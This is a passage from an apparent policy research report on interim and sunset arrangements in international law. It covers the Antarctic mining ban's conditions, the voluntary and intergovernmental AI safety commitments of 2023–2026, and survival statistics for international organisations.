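| Must a binding mining regime be in force before the ban ends? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a state withdraw if the amendment stalls? | No such right in the protocol | Yes, from three years after adoption, on two years' notice |

The last two rows make Article 25 unusual. The ban continues unless "a binding legal regime on Antarctic mineral resource activities" is in force. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the interests of states on all sides of the territorial disputes. An amendment adopted at a review conference to lift the ban must include such a regime, so governments cannot delete Article 7 and leave mining unregulated. According to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act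 2013*, the requirement also applies before 2048, and the Australian government agrees.

The 1988 convention would have come close to meeting this description. It set out a binding regime with a procedure for deciding which projects were acceptable, and it protected territorial claims. But in 1989 important governments did not want any mining, and different drafting would not have changed that.

### What changes in 2048

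From 2048, any one Consultative Party can call a conference on the mining ban. If no party asks for one, or if the conference fails to agree, the ban continues unchanged, although many people believe it expires that year.

Even under the easier voting rules, any of the 26 original states could stop an amendment from entering into force. Up to six of them could vote against it at a review conference without defeating it, but all 26 would still have to ratify it. The formal change mainly affects newer members. The three states that had joined since 1991, bringing the number of Consultative Parties to 29 by 2016, would lose the power to block an amendment alone.

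The withdrawal clause could change the politics more. Daily Maverick (2024) points out that when governments negotiated the protocol in 1991, the United States wanted a ban that could end, and the result was a compromise. If a review conference adopts an amendment to allow mining and the amendment is not in force three years later, any party may give notice to leave the protocol. Withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice. Even if a conference voted early in 2048, no party could leave by this route before 2053.

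A government that wants to mine can use the withdrawal clause only after 20 of the original 26 states vote for an amendment with a complete mining regime, so seven of them can block withdrawal. If 20 do agree, a state that refuses to ratify risks a worse outcome than the regime it blocked, because the others could leave and mine without the protocol's environmental rules. The clause therefore weakens a single state's veto once most governments support mining, but gives almost no help to a small minority that wants to mine.

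No other article lets a state withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a government could try to argue that the parties intended a wider right to leave. That would be hard to argue because the parties provided only one way to withdraw and attached strict conditions to it.

Governments have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048. The ban has no expiry date, although governments can still end it. In 2016 the 29 Consultative Parties unanimously resolved to keep it, partly in response to press reports that it would expire, according to Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*. In 2023 they adopted a declaration in Helsinki that warned against the same myth. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* notes that this declaration is not binding and objects that officials play down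 the possibility of lifting the ban.

This mistake could matter because if enough governments and companies expect mining to become legal in 2048, they may prepare for it and then press for the change. The reaffirmations help mainly by discouraging this. In 2022 the researchers Alan Hemmings and Patrick Flamm proposed an immediate ban on Antarctic oil and gas that governments could never undo, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). An irreversible ban is hard to achieve under international law, because the parties to a treaty can always change it if they all agree.

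### A counterexample to Finke's survey?

Finke found no treaty with criteria for ending the whole agreement, but his survey did not cover whaling or Antarctica. Article 25 comes closer to such criteria than anything he examined, because it states in advance what must exist before a prohibition can end.

The Antarctic mining ban is only a partial counterexample, because meeting its condition would end the ban but leave the rest of the protocol in force, including its rules on waste, wildlife and environmental assessment. In Finke's terms, it has a relaxation condition rather than a termination condition. His finding about whole treaties therefore stands, but drafters can use the ban as a precedent for relaxation conditions.

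The condition that a binding regime be in force also differs in kind from the ones that he and MIRI want for AI, because it cannot be met without governments' consent. A condition such as "researchers can reliably control advanced AI" could in principle be true even if some governments denied it. The treaty condition is much easier to verify, because anyone can check which treaties are in force, but it does not measure whether mining, or AI, has become safe. Governments could agree on a bad regime, or refuse a good one, as Australia and France arguably did.

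An AI agreement could follow Article 25 by providing that a limit on computing power continues unless a binding regime is in force with an agreed procedure for deciding which AI systems are acceptable. This would prevent governments from lifting the limit before they had a replacement. It would not specify when they should accept one, and governments that opposed AI altogether could withhold their consent indefinitely. No government has yet tried to leave the Antarctic agreement because of such a refusal. But the whaling moratorium restrained an industry that some members still wanted, and the governments that lost patience resumed hunting without the commission's approval.

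## AI arrangements already meant to give way to something else

The Antarctic mining ban can end only if binding rules on mining are in force. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 had a similar but much vaguer condition for ending, and they outlasted the administration that obtained them. Technical standards are meant to replace the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Most of the pledges that governments and companies announced in 2026 have neither an end date nor a planned successor. Few of these arrangements are legally binding and hardly any are agreements between states, so they are weaker evidence than the treaties, but they are the only direct evidence on AI so far.

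### The commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included letting testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased models from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

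According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden administration described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. It planned to seek legislation at home and an international code of conduct with its allies.

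This is a successor clause with no long-stop date, and it doesn't specify whose regulations count. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, assumed that the companies were waiting for federal regulators and called the timing an open question. The EU and China were already further ahead in regulating AI. A company that wanted to drop the commitments could now argue that the EU's AI Act meets the condition, because its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An American official could reply that only American law counts, because the companies made the commitments at the White House.

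The clause is just as unclear about how much the regulations must cover. One of the eight commitments is to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which a safety law is unlikely to require. On a strict reading the condition may never be met, though a law on testing and security might be enough on a looser one. The clause also doesn't assign anyone to decide whether the condition has been met.

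The scope of the commitments is uncertain too. Where the July version mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", for which its examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means 2023, these commitments now cover nearly every important new model, but if the frontier moves, they don't apply to a signatory that always stays slightly behind its rivals. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the most advanced one its own developer has produced.

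### After a change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land (2026). The companies' commitments were separate from the order, and Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid them.

The revocation exposed a weakness in the clause, which had no provision for reviving the commitments if the regulations that replaced them were repealed. Biden's order had put some mandatory duties on developers. If those duties had been broad enough to count as the awaited regulations, the commitments would have ended when the duties took effect, and Trump's revocation would have left neither in force. GATT's drafters had planned for a similar case. If the Havana Charter had entered into force and later lapsed, the suspended part of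 GATT would have applied again while its members decided what to do.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily, so the order falls well short of the regulation that the 2023 clause anticipated. Three months later, in a letter released by ARI (2026), campaigners were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews.

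The 2023 commitments therefore remain formally in place, but it is harder to tell how far companies are following them. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

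A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The low score on model weights is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because companies might have tested their models and run bug bounties even if they hadn't promised to. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so even a diligent company could not prove its compliance to an official body.

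American law does provide some enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which could include breaking a public promise, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A company would therefore risk FTC action if it claimed to follow the commitments while ignoring them, but it would be much harder to accuse of deception if it openly abandoned them.

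The commitments are limited evidence about treaties because companies rather than states made them, including the two signatories from outside the United States, Cohere (Canadian) and Stability AI (British). The Vienna Convention does not apply, and no company needs a legislature's consent to join or leave. This made the commitments quick to obtain and may also explain why they survived the change of president, since Trump had no official act to revoke. A treaty would be harder to abandon quietly, but it could also prompt a new government to withdraw formally.

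The wording still shows treaty drafters why a successor clause should name the law or treaty that will take over, or at least specify who decides whether a proposed successor qualifies.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, contains a successor clause. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Because these duties are fairly general, independent experts drafted a code of practice with detailed ways to meet them.

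Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a company may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company that uses neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

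Article 56 set a deadline for the code but none for the standards. The code was due by 2 May 2025, and the Commission could issue common rules itself if no code was finished by 2 August. The Commission published the code on 10 July. At that time there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The standards bodies were working on standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had already missed their first deadline. If a standard for general-purpose models takes as long or never appears, companies can continue to rely on the code.

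The change from code to standard could leave some duties uncovered. Under the Act, companies can rely on the code only until "a" standard is published, but following a standard gives a presumption of compliance only for the duties it covers. If the first standard covered only documentation, then on a literal reading companies could no longer rely on the code for their other duties, even though no standard covered them. The Commission could more sensibly let companies keep using the code for those duties, and Article 56 encourages it to adapt codes as standards emerge.

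Delay in replacing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with a standard does less harm than delay in the test-ban case, because the AI Act's duties are permanent and only the method of proving compliance is provisional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both still have to obey the Act. The main danger is that the eventual standard will be weaker than the code, since industry experts help write European standards.

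The EU can make this work because it has courts and a Commission that can fine companies. An AI treaty among thirty governments probably would have neither at first, but it could still borrow the structure by making the duty to admit inspectors permanent and only the inspection manual provisional. Disagreement about the manual's replacement would then not interrupt inspections.

### The White House Accord

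On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method.

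None of the accord's reported provisions sets an end date or names a successor. The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. They also said they were committed to the controls whether or not a law required them.

In 2023 the companies planned to keep their commitments only until regulation arrived, and the White House said that new laws were necessary. The 2026 accord treats legislation as optional and would continue alongside any law that passed. This avoids a gap if a successor law is repealed, but it also removes any expectation that a law will come. A company that prefers voluntary rules can keep the accord and lobby against legislation without contradicting anything it signed.

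The new accord also does not satisfy the 2023 clause, because it is another voluntary pledge. Five of its six signatories had made the 2023 commitments, so both pledges presumably still apply to them. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven companies to commit in 2023 but did not sign in 2026, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

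Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility and suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises, but questions how long voluntary rules can govern AI. The accord could also acquire legal force through the courts. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If courts came to regard using an outside auditor as normal practice, a company that dismissed its auditor could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. The accord might then keep some of its effect after its signatories had lost interest.

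An executive order signed on the same day created at least a small opening for legislation by giving the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Only Congress can put the definition into law, and doing so would establish what a future law might cover without requiring anything of companies.

The accord has had some deadlines since 3 December, when officials met the companies. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

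These dates concern how the accord starts, so they don't make it temporary. But like the Intelsat duties that governments met on time, they give each task a date and a responsible party. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but will find it harder to judge whether that auditor is allowed to look at anything important.

### The Paris Declaration

Six weeks after the accord, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that goes further on several points. Developers committed to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training. All signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has no end date, review date or successor clause.

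The declaration points cautiously towards something more permanent. Its signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents, but they do not promise to create one, and no government has to convene talks about it. Unlike GATT, the declaration also sets no deadline.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments on 9 November and left the declaration open to others. The Dutch government's copy, published the next day, lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian copy omits from the same passage. Governments can revise a political declaration this quickly because it creates no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports a complaint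 from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

The United States and China are not on either list. The companies involved also differ from one arrangement to the next.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
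| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |

The gaps would complicate any handover. To replace all three arrangements with a permanent regime, governments would have to release each company from a different set of promises. In practice they could let the pledges lapse, since none is a treaty. But a company facing stricter permanent rules could cite an older pledge as proof that it was already doing enough.

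### The call for a permanent institution

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. According to Anews, Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites.

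By 23 September, 22 leaders had endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish call. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. The declaration cites the call approvingly but leaves out the proposal for an institution. That omission may have made it easier to attract signatures, including those of companies.

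The call includes both immediate measures and a permanent body but does not connect them. Testing and incident reporting would neither end when the body opened nor automatically become its responsibility. Governments could make that connection later, but they would first need to agree on an interim arrangement with its own members and rules. The call also sets no date for negotiations, and the word "explore" commits its supporters to very little.

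Someone would have to decide when AI had crossed a threshold, as with the AGI trigger in Forethought's draft treaty. The stakes would be lower here, because crossing a threshold would only require states to meet.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call to control frontier AI models. On the same day, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, but these do not set an end date for the panel.

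The panel could supply evidence about thresholds, but it is not an early version of the proposed institution. Unlike the test-ban commission, it has no inspectors to train and no future organisation that it must hand its work to. If governments want it to become something larger, they will have to give it new functions, much as GATT's members did with their borrowed secretariat.

### An organisation in Shanghai

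On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The headquarters will be in Shanghai.

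China presents the organisation as a vehicle for international cooperation and global governance of AI, not as a stopgap, so its founders see it as a definitive arrangement. Its agreement may still matter as a precedent for how quickly an AI body can start work. Such agreements usually need ratification as well as signatures. If the organisation can begin with whichever founders ratify first, it could be operating before UN members have finished exploring their own institution.

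Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and two months later welcomed the call from Finland and Norway. He may see no conflict, since the Shanghai organisation could focus on cooperation while a UN institution verified compliance with safety rules. But both could claim the right to set standards.

That would be a problem for an interim agreement meant to last "until an international AI organisation begins operating". China could say that the Shanghai body met the condition, while the United States insisted on waiting for a different one. Unlike the companies in 2023, the states would be arguing over a treaty obligation, and one side might stop admitting inspectors, claiming that the agreement had already ended. The drafters could prevent this by naming the successor, or by requiring the interim members to confirm by vote that a new body was ready to take over.

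## What the cases and larger samples show about persistence

The AI arrangements are too recent to show how long temporary regimes last, so most of the evidence has to come from the older cases, ten of which are listed in the table. Where a text set no term, the table gives the best indication of how long the founders expected the regime to last.

| Arrangement | Clause | Intended term | Actual duration | Default if the parties decided nothing | What ended it or kept it going | Did it still constrain its parties? |
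|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional aviation organisation (PICAO), 1945–47 | Successor clause with a long-stop date | At most 3 years | 22 months | Ended after 3 years | The permanent convention entered into force | Largely; members applied many of its standards |
| GATT, applied provisionally 1948–95 | Successor and review clauses | About 21 months | 48 years | Continued | The WTO agreement replaced it | Yes, except where older laws conflicted |
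| Intelsat interim agreement, 1964–73 | Successor clause with a duty to convene talks | About 5 years 4 months | 8.5 years | Continued | A permanent agreement replaced it | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, first term 1970–95 | Fixed term, then a vote on its length | 25 years | 25 years, then permanent | Unclear | A majority favoured permanence | Yes, for nearly all members |
| US–Soviet Interim Agreement on missiles, 1972–77 | Sunset clause | 5 years | 5 years in law, over 13 in practice | Ended | Matching statements prolonged it; the United States stopped in 1986 | Yes, though the limits were generous |
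| Antarctic mining restraint, 1977–98 | Acceptable-replacement clause | None stated | About 20 years | Continued | A permanent ban replaced it | Yes, but nobody was ready to mine |
| Whaling moratorium, from 1985/86 | Open-ended ban with a review clause | Review by 1990 | About 40 years so far | Continues | No three-quarters majority for new catch limits | Yes, for most members; three countries hunt commercially |
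| Test-ban commission, from 1996 | Successor clause | About 3 years | About 30 years so far | Continues | Nine named states have not ratified the treaty | Partly; it monitors but cannot inspect |
| Moratorium on digital duties, 1998–2026 | Sunset clause, renewable by consensus | About 2 years at a time | Almost 28 years | Ended | Repeated renewals, then two vetoes | Yes, until it expired |
| New START, 2011–26 | Sunset clause with one extension | 10 years, at most 15 | 15 years | Ended | The two parties agreed no replacement | Limits yes; inspections stopped in 2020 |

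### Possible causes

The default rule, meaning whether an arrangement continues or ends if no one acts, accounts for much of the pattern. Five of the arrangements continued unless someone replaced them, and none of the five ended early. GATT and the test-ban commission both lasted far longer than their founders seem to have expected. Of the four set to end by default, PICAO and New START stayed within their maximum terms. The other two do not fit the pattern well, because the moratorium on digital duties survived for almost 28 years although any member could have ended it, and the superpowers observed their missile limits for more than eight years after the agreement expired. The default rule also does not explain why Intelsat overran by three years and GATT by 46.

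Long-stop dates are almost untested. Only PICAO started with one, and it closed 14 months before that date. New START's limit on extensions worked similarly, and the treaty ended without a successor. The dates that caused the least trouble were those governments set once they knew what would come next, such as the deadline GATT's members chose in December 1994. A long-stop date can end an arrangement, but none of the dates in these cases forced governments to agree on a replacement.

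A duty to hold talks led more reliably to meetings than to agreements. The United States convened the Intelsat conference on time, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met when the treaty's 25-year term ended. GATT's members, who shared the duty to meet, postponed their meeting for almost five years. The gap between talks and agreement was widest in whaling, where the commission considered new catch limits many times but never lifted the moratorium.

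The share of states that must approve a replacement predicts the delay rather well. PICAO's successor needed any 26 of the 52 states at Chicago and arrived early. Intelsat's needed two-thirds and came three years late. New whaling limits need three-quarters and the test-ban treaty needs all 44 states on its list, and neither is in place. But the Madrid Protocol, which made the Antarctic mining ban permanent, needed all 26 Consultative Parties and got their approval in just over six years. The Havana Charter could have entered into force among whichever governments accepted it, but it failed because the others would not go ahead without the United States.

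Who benefited from the status quo helps explain both exceptions. No Antarctic party had a mine to close, and GATT's members already had their tariff cuts. The 1977 Antarctic meeting is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. A permanent treaty replaced its interim fishing rules, which conservationists found too weak, within about five years, whereas the mining ban they liked lasted twenty.

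Intelsat fits this explanation poorly. The United States gained most from the interim terms and could block any change to them, but it gave way, largely because the system needed other countries' ground stations. The explanation is also easy to apply with hindsight, since almost any regime that lasts benefits someone whom an analyst can identify afterward. Default rules and voting thresholds are less open to this problem because they are written down before anyone knows the outcome.

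The cases best fit a pattern in which the interim regime continues by default and at least one party can block the successor and is content to wait. GATT, whaling and the test ban fit this pattern, but Intelsat does not. Ten cases are too few to separate five causes, and the causes are not independent. For example, governments that feared being bound alone insisted on the test ban's 44-state rule, so the threshold partly reflects who stood to lose.

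### Famous survivors

The cases are also subject to selection bias. Historians write about GATT's provisional status because it lasted 48 years, while a provisional arrangement that gave way to a permanent treaty after eighteen months may be recorded only in a few pages of a treaty collection.

The distortion can be large. Imagine 100 interim arrangements, of which 80 end within three years and 20 last for decades. If researchers come across 5% of the short-lived ones and half of the long-lived ones, they will study four short-lived cases and ten long-lived ones. They will conclude that 71% of interim arrangements persist, when the true figure is 20%.

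Counting only arrangements that exist today creates a similar problem, because it overrepresents long-lived ones. If governments steadily founded equal numbers of two-year and thirty-year arrangements, about 94% of those existing at any moment would be thirty-year ones (30 out of every 32).

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) complains in *Death of international organizations* that scholars have written at length about why NATO survived the Cold War but have made surprisingly few comparisons to alliances that dissolved when the threat faded. The ten cases above include some quick endings, but all ten are well documented, so their average overrun is a poor guide to what usually happens.

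### How often treaties have an end date

A random sample avoids the bias of looking only at famous agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) uses one from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most agreements in the sample have a finite term, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. A sunset clause in an AI agreement would therefore be ordinary, and other governments need not read it as a sign of weak commitment.

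An earlier working paper with the same title, Koremenos (2009), describes the method. One set of coders answered more than 500 questions about the design of each agreement. A different set identified the problems the governments were trying to solve, using only the agreement's aims and background. Using separate coders prevents them from inferring the problem from the clause it is supposed to explain. At that stage, the analysis of those problems covered 145 agreements, 71 of them economic.

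Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that governments choose finite terms to insure themselves against a bad bargain, much as they use exit clauses. She finds that finite terms become more common as uncertainty and aversion to risk increase, and less common as they become more burdensome. The 2009 figures are consistent with this. Economic agreements have finite terms more often than environmental ones, and uncertainty about how circumstances would develop was a problem in 80% of the economic agreements, compared with 48% of the environmental ones.

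*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* offers a different account, arguing that the treaties and institutions already in place when governments negotiate significantly influence how long they make an agreement last. The two accounts are compatible, since a government might want insurance and still copy the duration of a neighbouring treaty.

End dates may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. The reasoning is that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Some of the gap could also arise because governments may prefer permanent treaties on the subjects that are hardest to negotiate.

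All these figures describe the terms of treaties. They do not show how many treaties ended on their end dates, how many the parties renewed, or how many the parties kept observing informally.

### Leaving instead of ending

A government unhappy with a treaty can often leave it instead of ending it for everyone. About 70% of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have a withdrawal clause. Finke compared his four months with 86 notice periods from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), and roughly seven in ten of those agreements require at least four months' notice. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, point out that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months, so drafters evidently give notice periods some thought.

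Departures do not always threaten a regime. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but the departure of a regional hegemon is associated with survival. Many hegemons later return, often after reforms. The whaling moratorium likewise survived the exit of Japan, one of its strongest opponents.

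Easy exit could help an interim arrangement persist, because discontented members who can leave have less need to press for a successor. But if enough of them leave, the arrangement may collapse before a successor is ready.

### How international organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tracked 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Of those 218, 61 were replaced by a successor, 58 were dissolved by governments, 48 lapsed through inactivity, and 40 merged with another organisation or were absorbed into one. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002.

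The four expiries among 218 deaths are weak evidence of what happens to organisations with an end date, because governments found most organisations without one and the dataset does not record how many had one. It also leaves out some bodies that governments never meant to be permanent, such as provisional tribunals. The 61 successions are more relevant, since the founders of an interim body usually hope it will end that way.

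The organisations that died had an average age of 23 at death. This understates the average lifespan because it excludes the 343 organisations that were still alive.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ending at a given moment. European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Each additional member was associated with about a 3% lower risk, although she warns that this may be because successful organisations attract more members. Technical and scientific bodies survived best, and when one ended, a new body often took over its work. Security organisations had about an 80% higher risk of ending than economic ones when replacement by a successor is counted as survival.

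PICAO closely fits the technical pattern. The lapse of New START looks more like the security pattern, though New START was a two-party treaty rather than an organisation.

These results depend heavily on which organisations are counted. Koremenos cites a study by Shanks and colleagues in which only two-thirds of the organisations existing in 1981 were still active in 1992. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that about 5% of organisations ended during the 1980s. One reason for the gap is that Shanks and colleagues included organisations created by other organisations, which ended at a higher rate. An AI inspectorate created by a United Nations resolution might belong in that group, but one with its own treaty would not.

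### Alive, dead or neither

Counting deaths misses organisations that exist but do very little, which Gray (2018) calls zombies. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, she measured the vitality of international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were zombies, and about 10% were essentially dead. Organisations that could attract talented staff and act with some autonomy were more likely to stay active.

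Zombie organizations can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012, an example Eilstrup-Sangiovanni repeats from Gray.

Gray's figures are a reason not to treat an interim arrangement's formal survival as success. But her approach measures how active an organisation is, not whether it constrains states. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. On that test, the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization would have looked like a zombie after 1950, although its staff were running GATT. Conversely, an arms treaty could look active because delegates met every year, even if both sides ignored its limits.

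Gray also notes that some organisations persist by taking on missions outside their founding charters. That fairly describes the interim commission's staff, who were supposed to be preparing for a different organisation.

### Do design and staff matter?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects its survival. They drew 150 organisations from a list of 534, in proportion to subject and region, and added a few prominent ones such as the United Nations and NATO. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new body, 9 had merged into an existing one, and 89 were still operating. They counted GATT as replaced.

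Staff size was the clearest predictor of whether an organisation died. Organisations with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of smaller ones, depending on the period. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. Large secretariats can broker compromises, find new tasks and lobby for money, and governments may hesitate to close an organisation they have spent so much on.

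The effect may be smaller than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra could find exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. When the literature on an organisation gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they counted it as small. Some failed organisations could have been counted as small mainly because they were poorly documented.

A large staff did not protect an organisation from replacement. This is consistent with the cases of PICAO and GATT, whose staff mostly moved to the successor organisations. A government that wants an interim body to close on time could therefore promise the body's staff jobs in the permanent one.

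Debre and Dijkstra found no effect of clauses that allow change on an organisation's risk of death, but their result doesn't rule out a large effect from sunset clauses. They coded sunset clauses together with amendment procedures, so an organisation with either one counted as flexible. The estimate is also very imprecise. With the standard error they report for 1945–2014, the 95% range runs from a risk about three-quarters lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

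Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so and less likely to die afterwards. Of the 60 organisations in the sample, 12 died, at an average age of about 15.

Disagreement among members made replacement more likely, although the sample has only 16 replacements and this finding could easily change. Governments that disagree can usually found a new organisation without the holdouts. The test-ban treaty doesn't allow this, so disagreement has prevented a replacement for thirty years.

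Researchers also disagree about whether outside shocks kill international organisations. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, identifies them as a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or from falling incomes. They suggest that major shocks mostly kill small organisations, which could reconcile the two findings. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organisations dissolve much less often than minor ones, though it counts 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

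None of these studies examines interim bodies separately. A better test would be to find every agreement in a treaty collection whose text describes it as provisional and follow each one until it ended.

### The chance of outlasting five years

Without such a study, we can still calculate what different assumptions imply. Suppose a successor has a 10% chance of taking effect in each year that the interim regime remains in place. The regime then has a 90% chance of lasting more than one year, about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of lasting more than five, a 35% chance of lasting more than ten, and a 4% chance of lasting more than thirty. The average wait for a successor is ten years.

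| Chance of a successor each year | Chance that the interim regime outlasts 5 years | Chance that it outlasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 37% | 10% | 1% |

A regime that its founders expect to last five years may therefore be more likely than not to last longer, even if talks on its successor are going reasonably well. To cut the chance of an overrun to 10%, the talks would need a 37% chance of succeeding each year.

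With a long-stop date at five years, the 59% becomes the chance that the regime ends with nothing to replace it. The date lowers that chance only if it makes governments work faster. If it raised the annual chance of a replacement from 10% to 20%, the risk of a gap would fall to 33%.

The rate is probably not constant. Governments need time to negotiate and ratify, so the chance in the first year or two is often close to zero. If it were zero for two years and 10% a year after that, the regime would outlast five years with probability 0.73. Deadlines also bunch decisions together, as when seven states ratified the Chicago convention on one day. Upheavals can change the odds for many organisations at once. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s.

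In her counts, the risk also seems to vary with age. About 8% of organisations died in their first ten years, and at least 12% of those that remained died in the next ten. She finds that losses slow after about thirty years, though she cautions that the period in which an organisation was founded may also matter.

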